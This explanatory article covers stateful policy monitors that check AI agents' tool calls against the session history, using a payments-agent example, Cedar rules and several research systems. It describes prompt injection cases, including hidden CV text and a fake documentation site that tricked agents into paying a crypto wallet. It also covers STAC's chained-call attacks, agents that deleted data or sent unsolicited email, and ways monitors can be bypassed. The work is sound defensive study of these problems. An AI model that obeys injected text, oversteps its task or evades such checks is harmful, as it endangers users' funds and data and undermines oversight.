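# Stateful policy evaluation for AI agents: checking each tool call against the history of the session

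## Agents, tool calls and the policy check between them

Stateful policy evaluation is a method for controlling what an AI agent does. A program outside the agent records the agent's actions during a session, checks each new action against that record, and blocks the first one that would break a rule. The method suits rules that depend on more than one action, such as a limit on total spending.

Since before language models existed, operating systems have placed a *reference monitor* between untrusted software and the files or network connections it tries to use. This program compares each action with an explicit policy. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy engine for agents built at Google and places it in this tradition. Unlike a conventional program, whose purpose its developers know in advance, an agent chooses its steps as it goes.

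### The agent loop

Brooker's *Agent Safety is a Box* defines an AI agent as something that runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool is a function that other software makes available to the model, such as one that reads an email, queries a database or sends a bank transfer. The language model only produces text, so it cannot run a tool itself. Instead, it writes a *tool call*, a structured request that contains the tool's name and arguments. A surrounding program, called the harness, reads the request, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input.

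Suppose a company asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The loop then runs like this:

1. The harness sends the model the task and a description of each tool.
2. The model replies with a tool call: run `lookup_account` with the supplier's name.
3. The harness runs the lookup and appends the account number to the conversation.
4. The model reads the longer conversation and replies with a second call: run `transfer_funds` with that account number and the amount due.
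5. The harness makes the transfer and appends the confirmation.
6. The model writes a closing message with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

In a real task, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls between one user message and the final answer, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent. A model can also request several tools in the same reply.

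Between steps 4 and 5, the model has requested the transfer but no money has moved. A policy check has to happen here, before the tool runs. For most tools, the developer's code runs the function, so the developer can put a check in front of it. But Anthropic's *How tool use works* lists a few tools, including web search and code execution, that Anthropic runs on its own servers. The developer's application usually receives those calls together with their results, too late to stop them.

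### Two reasons a call may be wrong

One reason is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, and the model follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the system to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the CV, and the model treats this text as an instruction. NIST, the US standards agency, also uses the name *agent hijacking* for attacks that reach an agent through outside data.

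Attackers have already tried this with payments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website that the security company Zscaler found posing as the documentation of a Python library. In hidden text, the attacker told visiting agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, payable to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler ran its own agent against the site with 26 language models, and the agent made the payment with four of them.

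Models differ widely in how well they resist attack. The safety company Gray Swan publishes test results for many of them in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers who had up to 15 attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, the best result, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, the worst. Even a 2.3% rate is a concern for an agent that moves money, because an attacker who can plant text in many documents gets many attempts.

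David C doubts that better training will bring the rate to zero. Programmers prevent SQL injection, an older attack, by making the database engine treat a query as an instruction and a customer's name as data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

The other reason is that agents make mistakes even when no attacker is involved. Over a long task, an agent may drift from its goal, misread a result or improvise an unwanted workaround. Tiffany and colleagues cite a web-browsing agent that got a "not found" message, collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. They also cite agents that emptied a user's inbox and deleted a production database. An agent that handles payments might similarly make up an account number.

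The cause of a bad tool call makes little difference to the policy check. A transfer to the wrong account is the same request whether it came from an attacker or a mistake, and the check can block it without knowing which.

### Why the check sits outside the model

The simplest way to give an agent a rule is to write it into the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before every task. *Concordat* (2026) gives the example of an airline's customer-service agent that must describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. In almost every deployed agent framework, according to the paper, such a rule is only a sentence in the prompt. Breaches are easy to miss. In the paper's experiments, the benchmark τ-bench scored most conversations that broke the confirmation rule as successes, because the booking often ended up as the customer wanted.

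A more basic weakness of using a prompt as a safeguard is that the model applying the rule may be under an attacker's influence. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells AgentCore, a platform for running agents. For this reason, its *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the model as an untrusted actor. It argues that control should be applied in the program that runs the model's tool calls, because the model can affect the world only through that program.

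AWS discusses several other places to put a safeguard. A developer can fix the sequence of steps in advance, but then there is little reason to use an agent. A person can approve each sensitive action, but people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. Checks inside each tool's code are more reliable than prompts, but they are hard to audit when spread across dozens of tools. A single checkpoint between the agent and all its tools keeps the checks in one place.

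Brooker, an engineer at AWS, calls this arrangement a box, meaning a deterministic layer of control outside the agent with one opening through which every tool call must pass. Brooker argues that training and careful prompting help an agent finish its work but cannot guarantee safety, because people want agents for their ability to find unexpected routes to a goal. Brooker also claims that no prompt can get past a policy at the edge of the box. This is true of the rule as written, but an agent under an attacker's control can still do any harm that the rules permit.

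The guarantee also depends on the agent having no way to bypass the policy check. In AWS's design, the network blocks the agent from sending traffic anywhere except through the gateway, which holds the policy. Tiffany and colleagues assume that their system can't be bypassed either, and that its tools behave as documented. Coverage can be narrower than a user might expect. Bolin explains that the sandbox in OpenAI's Codex applies only to the command-line tool that Codex itself provides, and tools from outside servers have to supply their own protections.

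A check on tool calls cannot make an agent do its task. If injected text persuades the agent to give up, there is no forbidden call to block.

### Policies, monitors and sessions

A *policy* is a set of rules that determine whether a proposed tool call may run. The *monitor* is the program outside the agent that applies the policy to each call and either passes the call to the tool or refuses it.

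A *session* is the sequence of calls and results that a policy treats as one history. Someone has to decide where it starts and ends. According to *Temporal policies*, AWS's documentation for AgentCore's session-aware rules, the calling application does this by attaching the same session ID to each request, and a new ID starts an empty history.

The *trace* is the ordered record of a session's calls, results and refusals, and a *prefix* is the part of a trace from its start up to some point. When the agent in the invoice example requests its transfer, the prefix contains the account lookup and its result. Some systems record more. For example, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) also includes the messages between user and agent, but leaves out the model's internal reasoning, which its monitors neither read nor restrict.

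*State* is what the monitor stores about the session. It can be much smaller than the trace, and a running total, a yes-or-no flag or a set of account numbers may be enough. The conversation serves as the agent's own memory, but it is a poor substitute for state. Codex replaces a conversation with a shorter version when it grows too long for the model, which could remove a detail that a rule depends on.

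### Stateless and stateful policies

A *stateless policy* decides on the current call alone. Take the rule that an agent may not issue any refund above $1,000. In Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed, it looks like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 1000 };
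```

Here `principal` is whoever makes the request, `action` is the tool, and `resource` is what the request acts on. The model's arguments are in `context.input`. Cedar denies any request that no `permit` statement covers, so the first statement is needed to allow refunds. The second blocks large refunds, because a matching `forbid` overrides any `permit`. The monitor allows a refund of $400 or exactly $1,000 and refuses one of $1,200. It would make the same three decisions at the start of a session or after fifty other calls.

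A rule that checks only the current call can still use some facts that arrive with it. A Cedar rule can use the current time and the caller's identity, which comes from a login token that the model cannot alter. One of AWS's examples blocks any refund more than 90 days after the order, so a request that passes today may fail next week. The rule is still stateless because the monitor reads a clock but stores nothing about the session.

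Cedar deliberately omits loops and stateful operations, so evaluation is fast and always finishes, and a separate program can translate a set of rules into mathematical formulas and check them for mistakes before anyone uses them. In an AWS example, a rule permits refunds only to customers whose tier is both Gold and Platinum, and the program detects that no customer can satisfy it. It also detects when a rule permitting Gold customers refunds under $100 never takes effect because another rule forbids them any refund under $500.

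A *stateful policy* is one whose decision also depends on earlier calls and results in the session. Besides the refund limit, Brooker mentions a rule that allows only one refund per order. A refund request doesn't show whether the agent has already refunded that order, so the monitor has to keep a set of refunded orders, add to it after each successful refund, and check it before the next one. A monitor also needs this kind of memory to stop attacks built from calls that each look harmless. Standard Cedar can't store such a set, but AWS has since extended it with conditions on session history in a language named Dogwood (InfoQ, August 2026).

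In this literature, a "static" policy is one that somebody wrote in advance, which is different from a "stateless" policy. Tiffany and colleagues use a language model to write a new policy for every task, because a transfer that is proper when the user asks for a refund is theft when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. Their policies are also stateful, but a static policy can be stateful too. For example, a company can write "one refund per order" once and apply it to every session for years.

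### The payments agent

The invoice-paying agent from the start of this section will serve as the running example. It works for a company's finance department and has four tools:

| Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `lookup_account` | name of a customer or supplier | that party's account number |
| `transfer_funds` | destination account, amount | confirmation or error |
| `read_record` | record number | the record's text and a label, "ordinary" or "confidential" |
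| `send_email` | recipient's address, message | confirmation or error |

The tools are narrow by design. Tiffany and colleagues point out that a policy can only be as precise as the tools allow. The effect of a money transfer is clear from its recipient and amount, but if a tool could run any Python program the model writes, the monitor would have to work out what the program does.

The company wants three rules to hold in every session:

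- **Rule 1.** After the agent has read a confidential record, it may not send email to anyone outside the company.
- **Rule 2.** The agent's transfers may not add up to more than $5,000 in one session.
- **Rule 3.** The agent may transfer money only to an account that an earlier lookup in the same session returned.

For Rule 1, an outsider is anyone whose email address is not on the company's domain. Rules 2 and 3 closely resemble rules in commercial use. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a cap on the sum of an agent's recent transfers and a rule that permits a transfer only to an account that a balance lookup returned within the past hour. This last rule prevents the agent from sending money to an account it invented.

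## Why some safety rules need the history of the session

No stateless policy can enforce the payments agent's three rules without also blocking work that the company wants done. The proof is short.

A stateless policy sorts all possible calls into two sets, permitted and refused. A session passes if and only if every call in it is permitted, so the same calls also pass in a different order or with some of them repeated. So no stateless policy can enforce a rule that accepts a session but rejects the same calls reordered or repeated. The set of permitted calls can depend on the time and the caller's identity, but not on what the agent did earlier in the session.

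### The three rules of the payments agent

Rule 1 forbids outside email after the agent has read a confidential record. Emailing a supplier and then opening such a record is harmless, but in the opposite order, the email could carry the record's contents out of the company. Both sessions consist of the same two calls, so a stateless policy that permits both calls permits both sessions. To prevent the leak, it has to refuse either all outside email or all reading of confidential records. But it can't tell from a request whether a record is confidential, because the request contains only a record number and the "confidential" label arrives with the tool's result.

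Rule 2 caps the session's transfers at a total of $5,000. Two transfers of $2,000 are allowed, but a third brings the total to $6,000 and breaks the rule. Limiting the size of each transfer doesn't enforce the cap, because the agent can make more transfers. With a limit of $1,000 per transfer, six transfers can still exceed the cap, and any other limit above zero fails in the same way. The $1,000 limit would also block payment of a single $4,500 invoice, which Rule 2 allows.

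For Rule 3, suppose the agent looks up a supplier and then requests a transfer of $900 to account 4471. If the lookup returned 4471, the transfer is correct. If it returned 8820, the agent has made up an account number or taken one from an attacker. Only the lookup's result differs between the two sessions, so a monitor that records every request but not the results can't tell them apart.

The company could instead write a fixed list of approved accounts, which a stateless policy can check. This would stop payments to invented accounts, but it would also block every new supplier until somebody updated the list. The agent could still pay the wrong supplier if that supplier was on the list.

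Tiffany and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with the example of a user who asks an agent to refund whoever sent money last week. A list of permitted tools can exclude email, but it must include `send_money`, which allows the agent to send any amount to any account. Limits on the arguments don't solve this, because nobody knows the right recipient and amount until the agent has read the transaction history.

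A stateless policy, which judges each action on its own, has to either allow some harmful sessions or block some harmless ones. *Contextual Policies in Omnigent*, an article by Zaharia, Nasi and colleagues about a Databricks tool that adds policies to existing agents, gives an example from programming. Uploading code to GitHub is usually fine after an agent has worked on a feature, but risky after it has downloaded an untrusted web page. With a stateless policy, a company would have to ban either the uploads or the downloads, or rely on approval prompts.

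### What the monitor has to remember

The table sorts history-dependent rules by what the monitor has to remember. Apart from the payments agent's rules, most of the examples come from AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), which sets out rules for an agent that helps a private bank's advisers manage portfolios.

| The rule depends on | Example | The monitor remembers |
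|---|---|---|
| Order | The agent must load the client's profile, then the portfolio, before rebalancing it | Which steps have finished |
| Prior approval | A trade over $25,000 needs an adviser's approval, and each approval covers one trade | Approvals not yet used |
| Counts and totals | Rule 2, or a limit of three transfers in five minutes | A counter or a running sum |
| Freshness | The agent may trade only if it fetched a market price in the last 30 seconds | The time of the last price |
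| A match with an earlier result | Rule 3 | Values that tools have returned |
| Mutual exclusion | The agent may not both approve and deny the same insurance claim | Which action it has taken on each claim |
| Exposure to private or untrusted data | Rule 1 | A flag for each kind of data |

None of this requires much storage, but the details of a rule can be tricky. A rule that requires approval, for example, has to specify when that approval is used up. In an example from AWS, a transfer uses up its approval only if it succeeds, so the agent can retry a failed transfer without asking again. In *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written company policies into checks on tool calls, any attempt uses up the approval, because an agent that keeps retrying on its own may end up making a different call from the one the user approved.

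To enforce a freshness rule, the monitor needs a clock and a record of when an earlier call happened. It can use the same kind of record to limit how long an agent works unsupervised. In the private bank example, the agent can no longer trade or rebalance after 15 minutes without contact with the adviser, but it can still look up prices.

Rules that match arguments to earlier results are useful beyond payments. *LedgerAgent* (2026) keeps a structured record of what a customer-service agent has read. It checks that the payment method appears in that record before a refund, and that the replacement item appears there before an exchange. These checks stop the agent from using a payment method or item it made up, though it can still choose the wrong one from those it has seen.

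Mutual exclusion is like an order rule that works in both directions, since whichever of the two actions comes first blocks the other. AWS writes it as two rules because a single rule would still allow the actions in the opposite order.

Neither a stateless policy nor one that remembers the session can check rules about the meaning of free text, which *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* puts in a separate class. One example from Tiffany and colleagues is whether an email faithfully summarises a document. Even a monitor that stored the full text of both couldn't decide this by comparing values, so a person or another model has to judge.

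### Exposure to private and untrusted data

The best-known rule about exposure began as advice on which tools not to combine. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He called this combination the *lethal trifecta*. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent collect private data and send it out through the external channel. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing.

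A single tool package can supply all three. Willison cites one for GitHub that could read private repositories and public issues, which anyone can file. It could also create pull requests, which an attacker could use to get the private data out.

Willison advised people who mix tools from different sources to avoid the combination. A company can follow this advice with a stateless policy that withholds one of the necessary tools in every session. But an agent like the one in the finance department can't do its job unless it can read records that may contain text from suppliers, read confidential records, and send email.

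Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies a similar idea to the session. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state (for example, by editing a file or moving money) or communicate externally.

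If a task needs all three and can't continue in a fresh session, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or another reliable check has to validate them.

A developer can follow the Rule of Two by fixing an agent's tools in advance, but Meta also lets an agent change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate when it starts using internal systems. It must not be able to switch back. A monitor can enforce this with two flags, one for untrusted text and one for private data. It sets each flag when a tool returns that kind of material and never clears it during the session. Once both flags are set, the monitor blocks any call that would change something or send information out, unless a person approves.

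Rule 1 of the payments agent needs only the flag for private data, so it is stricter about email than a version that also needs the flag for untrusted text. After reading a confidential record, the agent can't email an outsider even if nothing untrusted has entered the session. The two-flag version would allow that email, which is convenient, but it relies on the monitor recognising every source of untrusted text. Rule 1 also catches an agent that pastes a confidential figure into an email by mistake. Meta acknowledges that the Rule of Two doesn't sufficiently protect against agents' own errors.

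Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the Rule of Two because the trifecta covers only data theft, while an agent under an attacker's control can do other damage. But in a Hacker News thread about the post, also titled *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (as simonw) soon objected that Meta's diagram marks A and C together as safe, even though an agent with untrusted inputs and the power to change things can do harm without any private data. For example, a forged invoice could lead the payments agent to send $5,000 to a criminal before it had opened any confidential records. Rule 1 and the Rule of Two would both allow the transfer, and only Rule 3 would stop it, provided the lookup tool doesn't return the criminal's account.

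Omnigent's policy for Google Drive, by Zaharia and colleagues, uses "no write-down", a computer security rule much older than AI agents. An agent may normally write only to documents that it created in the same session. Once it opens a confidential document, it may write only to documents on the confidential list, which excludes even files it created earlier in the session unless they are on that list. Omnigent also offers a milder policy that adds points for each risky action and asks the user to approve emails once the total reaches a threshold.

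### Attacks built from harmless calls

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents themselves notice a harmful sequence, using 483 chains of two to six tool calls. Every call except the last is harmless by itself, and the last one completes the damage. In one chain, the agent compresses an important document into a ZIP archive, deletes the original as a duplicate, and later loses the document by deleting all ZIP files to save space.

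The researchers used language models to plan the chains and ran each chain in a simulated environment, such as a bank or an office, to confirm that it worked. In the tests, the conversation already contained the earlier calls when the agent joined it. An automated attacker, playing the user, then had up to three messages to get the agent to make the last call.

The attacks succeeded in 91.2% of cases on average, and in more than 90% for seven of the eight models. The rate for Magistral Small was 77.8%, partly because it sometimes failed to carry out the request. The agents hardly ever refused. The models were from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, so results may differ for current ones. The setting also favoured the attacker, who knew the tools and the data in advance. On 32 tasks with real file and browser tools, where the attacker saw only the tools' descriptions, the success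 rate against GPT-4.1 fell to 35.5%.

Real attackers use the basic tactic. Li and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which the attackers split their work into small tasks that looked innocent.

STAC is good evidence that an agent can't monitor itself. One defence was a prompt that told GPT-4.1 to weigh the harms and benefits of each call in light of the whole conversation. It cut the success rate of the attacker's first message from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third message the rate was back up to 86.7%, even though the model had the full history.

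The results are weaker evidence that only a stateful policy could stop these attacks. On 390 of the cases, a single request for the harmful result, without the earlier steps, worked 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full chain. Many of the last calls are also suspicious by type, being deletions, payments or exports, and *Formal Runtime Verification* flagged 71.8% of them with rules that in practice checked little besides the type. Such rules also stop ordinary deletions and payments. Deleting ZIP files, for example, is routine if the originals still exist, and a policy needs the history to check whether they do.

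### Passing the history in with the call

The application could instead supply the missing history to a stateless policy as an extra attribute of each call. For Rule 2, it would keep a running total of the session's transfers and attach it to every new request. An ordinary Cedar rule could then forbid a transfer whenever `context.session_total + context.input.amount > 5000`.

This works for every rule in the table. A stateful decision is always a fixed function of the current call and some summary of the past, so a stateless policy with the right summary will reach the right decision. AWS's own system, Dogwood, does something similar internally. According to InfoQ, it translates each condition on the session's history into a Cedar context field and fills in that field from the recorded events before Cedar evaluates the call.

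The objection is therefore right about what stateless languages can express, but something still has to keep the history. *Strobilus* (Baldo, Di Gianantonio and colleagues, 2026) argues that application code is a bad place for it. A separate policy language is meant to keep security rules out of the application, but if the application has to maintain the total, it is implementing part of Rule 2.

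The paper on Strobilus, an extension to Cedar, gives the example of a free service that limits each user's requests. A Cedar rule can permit a request while the user's counter is above zero, but Cedar can't reduce the counter, so the application's code must do it. If a developer forgets to do this in one part of the program, the limit stops working there, and reading the rule wouldn't reveal the mistake. Strobilus lets the policy's author write the update next to the rule, and the policy engine carries it out after each decision.

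Baldo and colleagues also found that keeping state in the policy engine could be faster than keeping it in the application. In a to-do list application, fetching or updating a list took 0.7 to 0.9 milliseconds with Strobilus, and 3.8 to 3.9 milliseconds with Cedar and state in the application. Much of the difference seems to come from converting the application's data into Cedar's format for each request, which a better-designed application might avoid.

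For an AI agent, the source of the attribute also matters. If the model can fill in a field that records the user's approval of a transfer, an attacker can tell the model to fill it in. *NOMOS* therefore never stores the agent's own claims as facts. Missing data is also dangerous, because a program might treat an absent total as zero. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks calls against a journal of earlier events, refuses an action if any relevant part of a rule fails to evaluate. If an application supplies its own attributes, its developers need to build both precautions.

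There are still good reasons to have the application track the history and pass it to the rule as an attribute. Cedar's automated analysis works on rules that read ordinary attributes, although it can't check that the attributes are correct. InfoQ reports that the analysis doesn't support Dogwood's conditions on history. The application may also have better information than the monitor. For a hard daily spending limit, a company's payment database is a better source than AWS's count because it records every transfer in every session. AWS counts only within one session, and a caller who controls the session ID can reset the count by starting a new one.

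With one or two rules and a reliable database, passing in an attribute is probably simpler. This becomes harder to maintain as rules and tools multiply, because each new rule may need more bookkeeping everywhere the application runs a tool. A careful developer would then move the bookkeeping into one component that receives every call and result and that the agent can't alter. That component and the policy check together form a monitor.

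## How a policy is run over a session, one call at a time

A monitor runs a loop of its own alongside the agent's. Before each tool call, it checks the call against the state, and after the call, it uses the result to update the state. In the strictest version, the session ends at the first call that fails the check:

```
state = empty
trace = empty list

for each call that the agent proposes:
    allowed, reason = check(state, call)
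    if not allowed:
        append (call, "blocked", reason) to trace
        stop the session
    result = run(call)
    append (call, result) to trace
    state = update(state, call, result)
```

The loop is the same for every policy; only the state and the functions `check` and `update` differ. For the payments agent, the state has three parts: the set of accounts that lookups have returned, the total of the session's transfers, and a flag for whether the agent has read a confidential record. They start as an empty set, zero and "no".

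| Tool | Check before the call | Update after the call succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| `lookup_account` | None | Add the returned account to the set |
| `transfer_funds` | The destination is in the set, and the total plus this amount is at most $5,000 | Add the amount to the total |
| `read_record` | None | Set the flag if the label is "confidential" |
| `send_email` | If the flag is set, the recipient is inside the company | None |

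Only a transfer needs both a check and an update. A lookup needs only an update, because it is always allowed but changes what the agent may do later. An email has to pass a check, but no later decision depends on it, so it needs no update.

### Why checking and updating are separate steps

The monitor has to check a call before it runs, but it often can't update the state until afterwards. Account numbers and record labels appear only in the tools' results. A transfer's amount is in the request, but the transfer may still fail.

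The check must also leave the state unchanged. Suppose the monitor added each transfer to the total while checking it. With $4,000 already spent, a blocked transfer of $2,000 would push the total to $6,000, and the monitor would then refuse even a $500 transfer that Rule 2 allows. Similarly, if one rule passes a call and uses up the user's approval, but another rule blocks the call, the approval is gone although no transfer took place. That should happen only if the policy's author intends it, as in NOMOS.

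Sapien, Google's policy engine, has a separate function for each step:

- `init(u)` takes the user's request `u`, generates a policy for it and installs the policy.
- `can_advance(a, p)` checks whether the agent may call tool `a` with arguments `p`. It returns yes or no, with a reason if the answer is no, and doesn't change the state.
- `advance(r)` records that the allowed call finished with result `r`, and updates the state.

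For a lookup, the harness would pass the tool's name and the supplier's name to `can_advance`, run the tool, and then pass the returned account number to `advance`. If `can_advance` returns no, the harness doesn't run the tool or call `advance`. The loop above would then stop, but Tiffany and colleagues instead send the agent the reason, including the source code of the condition that failed, and let the session continue.

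Alternatively, the monitor can work out the next state first and then test it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes this with two functions. The first, Δ, takes the current state *s* and a proposed call *t* and gives the next state, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*). The second, Π, labels each state "Allow" or "Block". If Π(*s′*) is "Block", the monitor refuses the call, discards *s′* and stays in *s*. Otherwise, the tool runs and *s′* becomes the current state. When the payments agent has spent $4,000 and requests another $2,000, Δ gives a state with a total of $6,000, which Π labels "Block".

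This makes Rule 2 simple to write as a limit on the total. But Δ uses only the state and the call, so it can't add an account number that a lookup hasn't returned yet. For Rule 3, the monitor would need a second update when the result arrives, which Sapien's `advance` performs.

AWS includes the current request in the history that a rule examines, so a rule that adds up transfers counts the new one. But suppose a company wants at least a minute between transfers, and its rule forbids any transfer if the history contains a transfer *request* from the last minute. Every new request would match itself, and the agent could never transfer anything. AWS's example avoids this by looking for a *response*, which the current request hasn't produced yet.

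### A session of six calls

Suppose the payments agent plans the six calls below. The last three columns show the state after each step.

| Step | Proposed call | Decision | Accounts looked up | Total | Confidential record read? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | none | $0 | no |
| 1 | `lookup_account`, which returns A-17 | Allowed | A-17 | $0 | no |
| 2 | `transfer_funds`, $2,000 to A-17 | Allowed | A-17 | $2,000 | no |
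| 3 | `transfer_funds`, $2,000 to A-17 | Allowed | A-17 | $4,000 | no |
| 4 | `read_record`, which returns a record labelled "confidential" | Allowed | A-17 | $4,000 | yes |
| 5 | `transfer_funds`, $2,000 to A-17 | Blocked by Rule 2 | A-17 | $4,000 | yes |
| 6 | `send_email` to an outsider | Never reached | | | |

Calls 2, 3 and 5 are identical, so the different decisions must result from the state. Call 3 would bring the total to $4,000, which is within the cap, but call 5 would bring it to $6,000, which exceeds it. Rule 3 does not block call 5, because A-17 is in the set, and the confidential record is irrelevant to a transfer. A transfer of $1,000 at this point would have passed, since it would have brought the total to exactly $5,000.

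The blocked call leaves the state as it was after call 4, but the trace gains a fifth entry with the call and the reason for the refusal. The session then ends, so the agent never sends the email. If the session had continued, Rule 1 would have blocked the email because call 4 had set the flag.

### How several rules combine

AWS's session-aware rules combine like ordinary Cedar rules: a call needs a matching `permit` (*deny by default*), and any matching `forbid` overrides it. The payments agent's policy could then consist of these rules:

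- Permit all calls to `lookup_account`, `read_record` and `send_email`.
- Permit a transfer if an earlier lookup returned the destination account (Rule 3).
- Forbid a transfer if it would take the session's total above $5,000 (Rule 2).
- Forbid an email to an outsider if the agent has read a confidential record (Rule 1).

At call 5, both the permit for Rule 3 and the forbid for Rule 2 match, so the monitor blocks the transfer. If a developer later gives the agent a tool that deletes records, the monitor will block calls to it until somebody writes a permit.

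Deny by default can also block more than the author intended. If the policy has no permit for lookups, the monitor refuses them, so no account enters the set and every transfer is refused too. AWS therefore pairs its version of Rule 3 with a plain permit for the lookup tool.

A more dangerous mistake is to write two requirements as two permits, because a call needs only one. In AWS's private bank example, the price check, the $60,000 session cap and the approval rule are three separate permits for the same trading tool, and the approval rule permits any trade under $25,000. If a bank installed them together as printed, the approval rule alone would let through a $15,000 trade even if its price was an hour old or it broke the session cap. The bank could fix this by joining all the conditions in one permit or by rewriting each requirement as a forbid.

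Under this scheme, the order of the rules makes no difference. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) proved the same property for a policy engine they built at Google DeepMind for agents that run shell commands. They also proved that a denial overrides other rules and that a denied action leaves the state unchanged. Their proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

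In the Tether paper's main example, by contrast, an action that matches no rule goes ahead by default. This is convenient for shell commands, which can do so many things that a policy author would struggle to list every harmless one, but it also lets through any harmful action the author didn't foresee.

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a system without permits. Its monitor runs three checks before each tool call, and failing any one of them can end the session. The monitor also tracks how sensitive the session's data has become. As with the flag for Rule 1, this level can rise during a session but never fall.

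### Whether a blocked attempt counts

If a session continues after a denial, the policy's author has to decide whether the blocked call counts towards limits on later calls. It shouldn't for Rule 2, because the rule limits the money the agent moves, and a blocked transfer moves none.

Counting blocked attempts towards a rate limit can lock an agent out. Help Net Security's *Strands Box*, an article about an AWS sandbox for agents, gives the example of a limit of three Slack posts in 10 minutes. Suppose the agent posts at minutes 0, 1 and 2, then tries again every minute. If only successful posts count, it can post again just after minute 10, when the first post is more than 10 minutes old. If blocked attempts count too, every retry prolongs the block, so the agent can't post until it stops trying for a while.

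Other rules depend on blocked attempts, since a denial may be a sign that the agent has gone wrong. One example in AWS's documentation forbids transfers for three minutes after the monitor has denied a balance lookup. AWS can support both kinds of rule because it records three kinds of event: a *request* for each authorised call, a *response* when the tool succeeds, and an *error* when the monitor denies the call or the tool fails. A rule can exclude blocked attempts by counting requests or responses, or detect them by checking for errors. Tether's state doesn't record denials, so its rules can't depend on them.

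A policy author also has to choose whether a running total counts requests or responses, because an allowed call may still fail. If the bank rejects a $2,000 transfer, a total based on requests still includes the $2,000, and the policy may then block a payment that is within the cap. A total based on responses avoids this, but it misses a transfer that times out after the money has moved, and it can miss transfers still in progress when the agent makes several calls at once. Counting requests is therefore safer for a spending cap.

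### Re-reading the trace or updating a summary

The monitor could store only the trace, instead of a total, a flag and a set, and recompute those values at each call. To check call 5, it would go back through the four earlier entries, add up the two transfers and find the lookup that returned A-17. Both methods reach the same decision, but they use different amounts of computation and memory.

Re-reading the history takes longer as the session grows. Before call 200, the monitor reads 199 entries, and over all 200 calls it reads 19,900. Over a 400-call session it reads 79,800, so twice as many calls take about four times as much work. With a summary like the payments agent's, the monitor does one quick check and one quick update per call, however long the session is.

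InfoQ reports that the time to evaluate a rule in AWS's Dogwood language can depend on the length of the event log. AWS limits this time by fetching only the events that the rules need and deleting events more than 24 hours old.

A full trace also takes more memory, especially if the tools return whole documents. Researchers studied this problem long before AI agents. *Efficient Runtime Monitoring with Metric Temporal Logic* (2013), about a security monitor for Android, calls a monitor *trace-length independent* if it only has to track a fixed number of states. An algorithm it cites, by Havelund and Rosu, needs just two states in the history to check rules about the order of events. For rules with time limits, according to *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026), the monitor must also store a set of relevant points in time. For example, to enforce a limit of three transfers in five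 minutes, it only needs the times of the last three transfers.

Some rules can't be checked from a fixed-size summary of the session. Rule 3 requires the monitor to remember every account that a lookup has returned, because the agent might pay any of them later. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013) makes the general point that, for some rules about data, any monitor needs an amount of memory that depends on the length of the trace. This hardly matters for the payments agent, since even a few hundred account numbers take up far less space than the records and emails in the trace.

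A summary can also track data through a long chain of steps. Suppose an agent copies a secret file to a temporary file, copies that into a report, and uploads the report. Tether keeps a sensitivity label for each file and gives the same label to every copy, so one rule against uploading sensitive files still applies after any number of copies. Sistla and colleagues argue that monitors based on an event history can follow such a chain only for a fixed number of steps.

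A summary's main drawback is that it contains only what the current rules need. If the company introduced a limit on the number of different suppliers paid per session, a monitor that had stored only the total couldn't apply the limit to a session already under way. A monitor that had kept the trace could run the new policy over the recorded calls to rebuild the state.

Sapien does this when it has to extend a policy during a task. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, Sapien can't write the detailed rules until the agent has read the list. Sapien then adds the new rules and replays the recorded calls to reconstruct the state. AWS takes a simpler approach and ends any open session when somebody adds or changes a session-aware rule. The application then has to start a new session, which would reset the payments agent's total to zero.

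For simple rules, checks take little time compared with the model. In Tiffany and colleagues' tests, a check without an AI judge took less than a millisecond, and intercepting and logging a call added about 15 to 45 milliseconds on a benchmark of long tasks. On the same benchmark, getting a new proposal from the model after a blocked call took 7.2 to 10.7 seconds on average, depending on the model. A monitor can therefore keep both a summary for quick decisions and a trace for audits and replay without slowing the agent much.

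### Where the monitor sits

The monitor can run in the agent's own program, at a gateway or in a sandbox. Its location determines which actions the monitor observes and how easily the agent could interfere with it.

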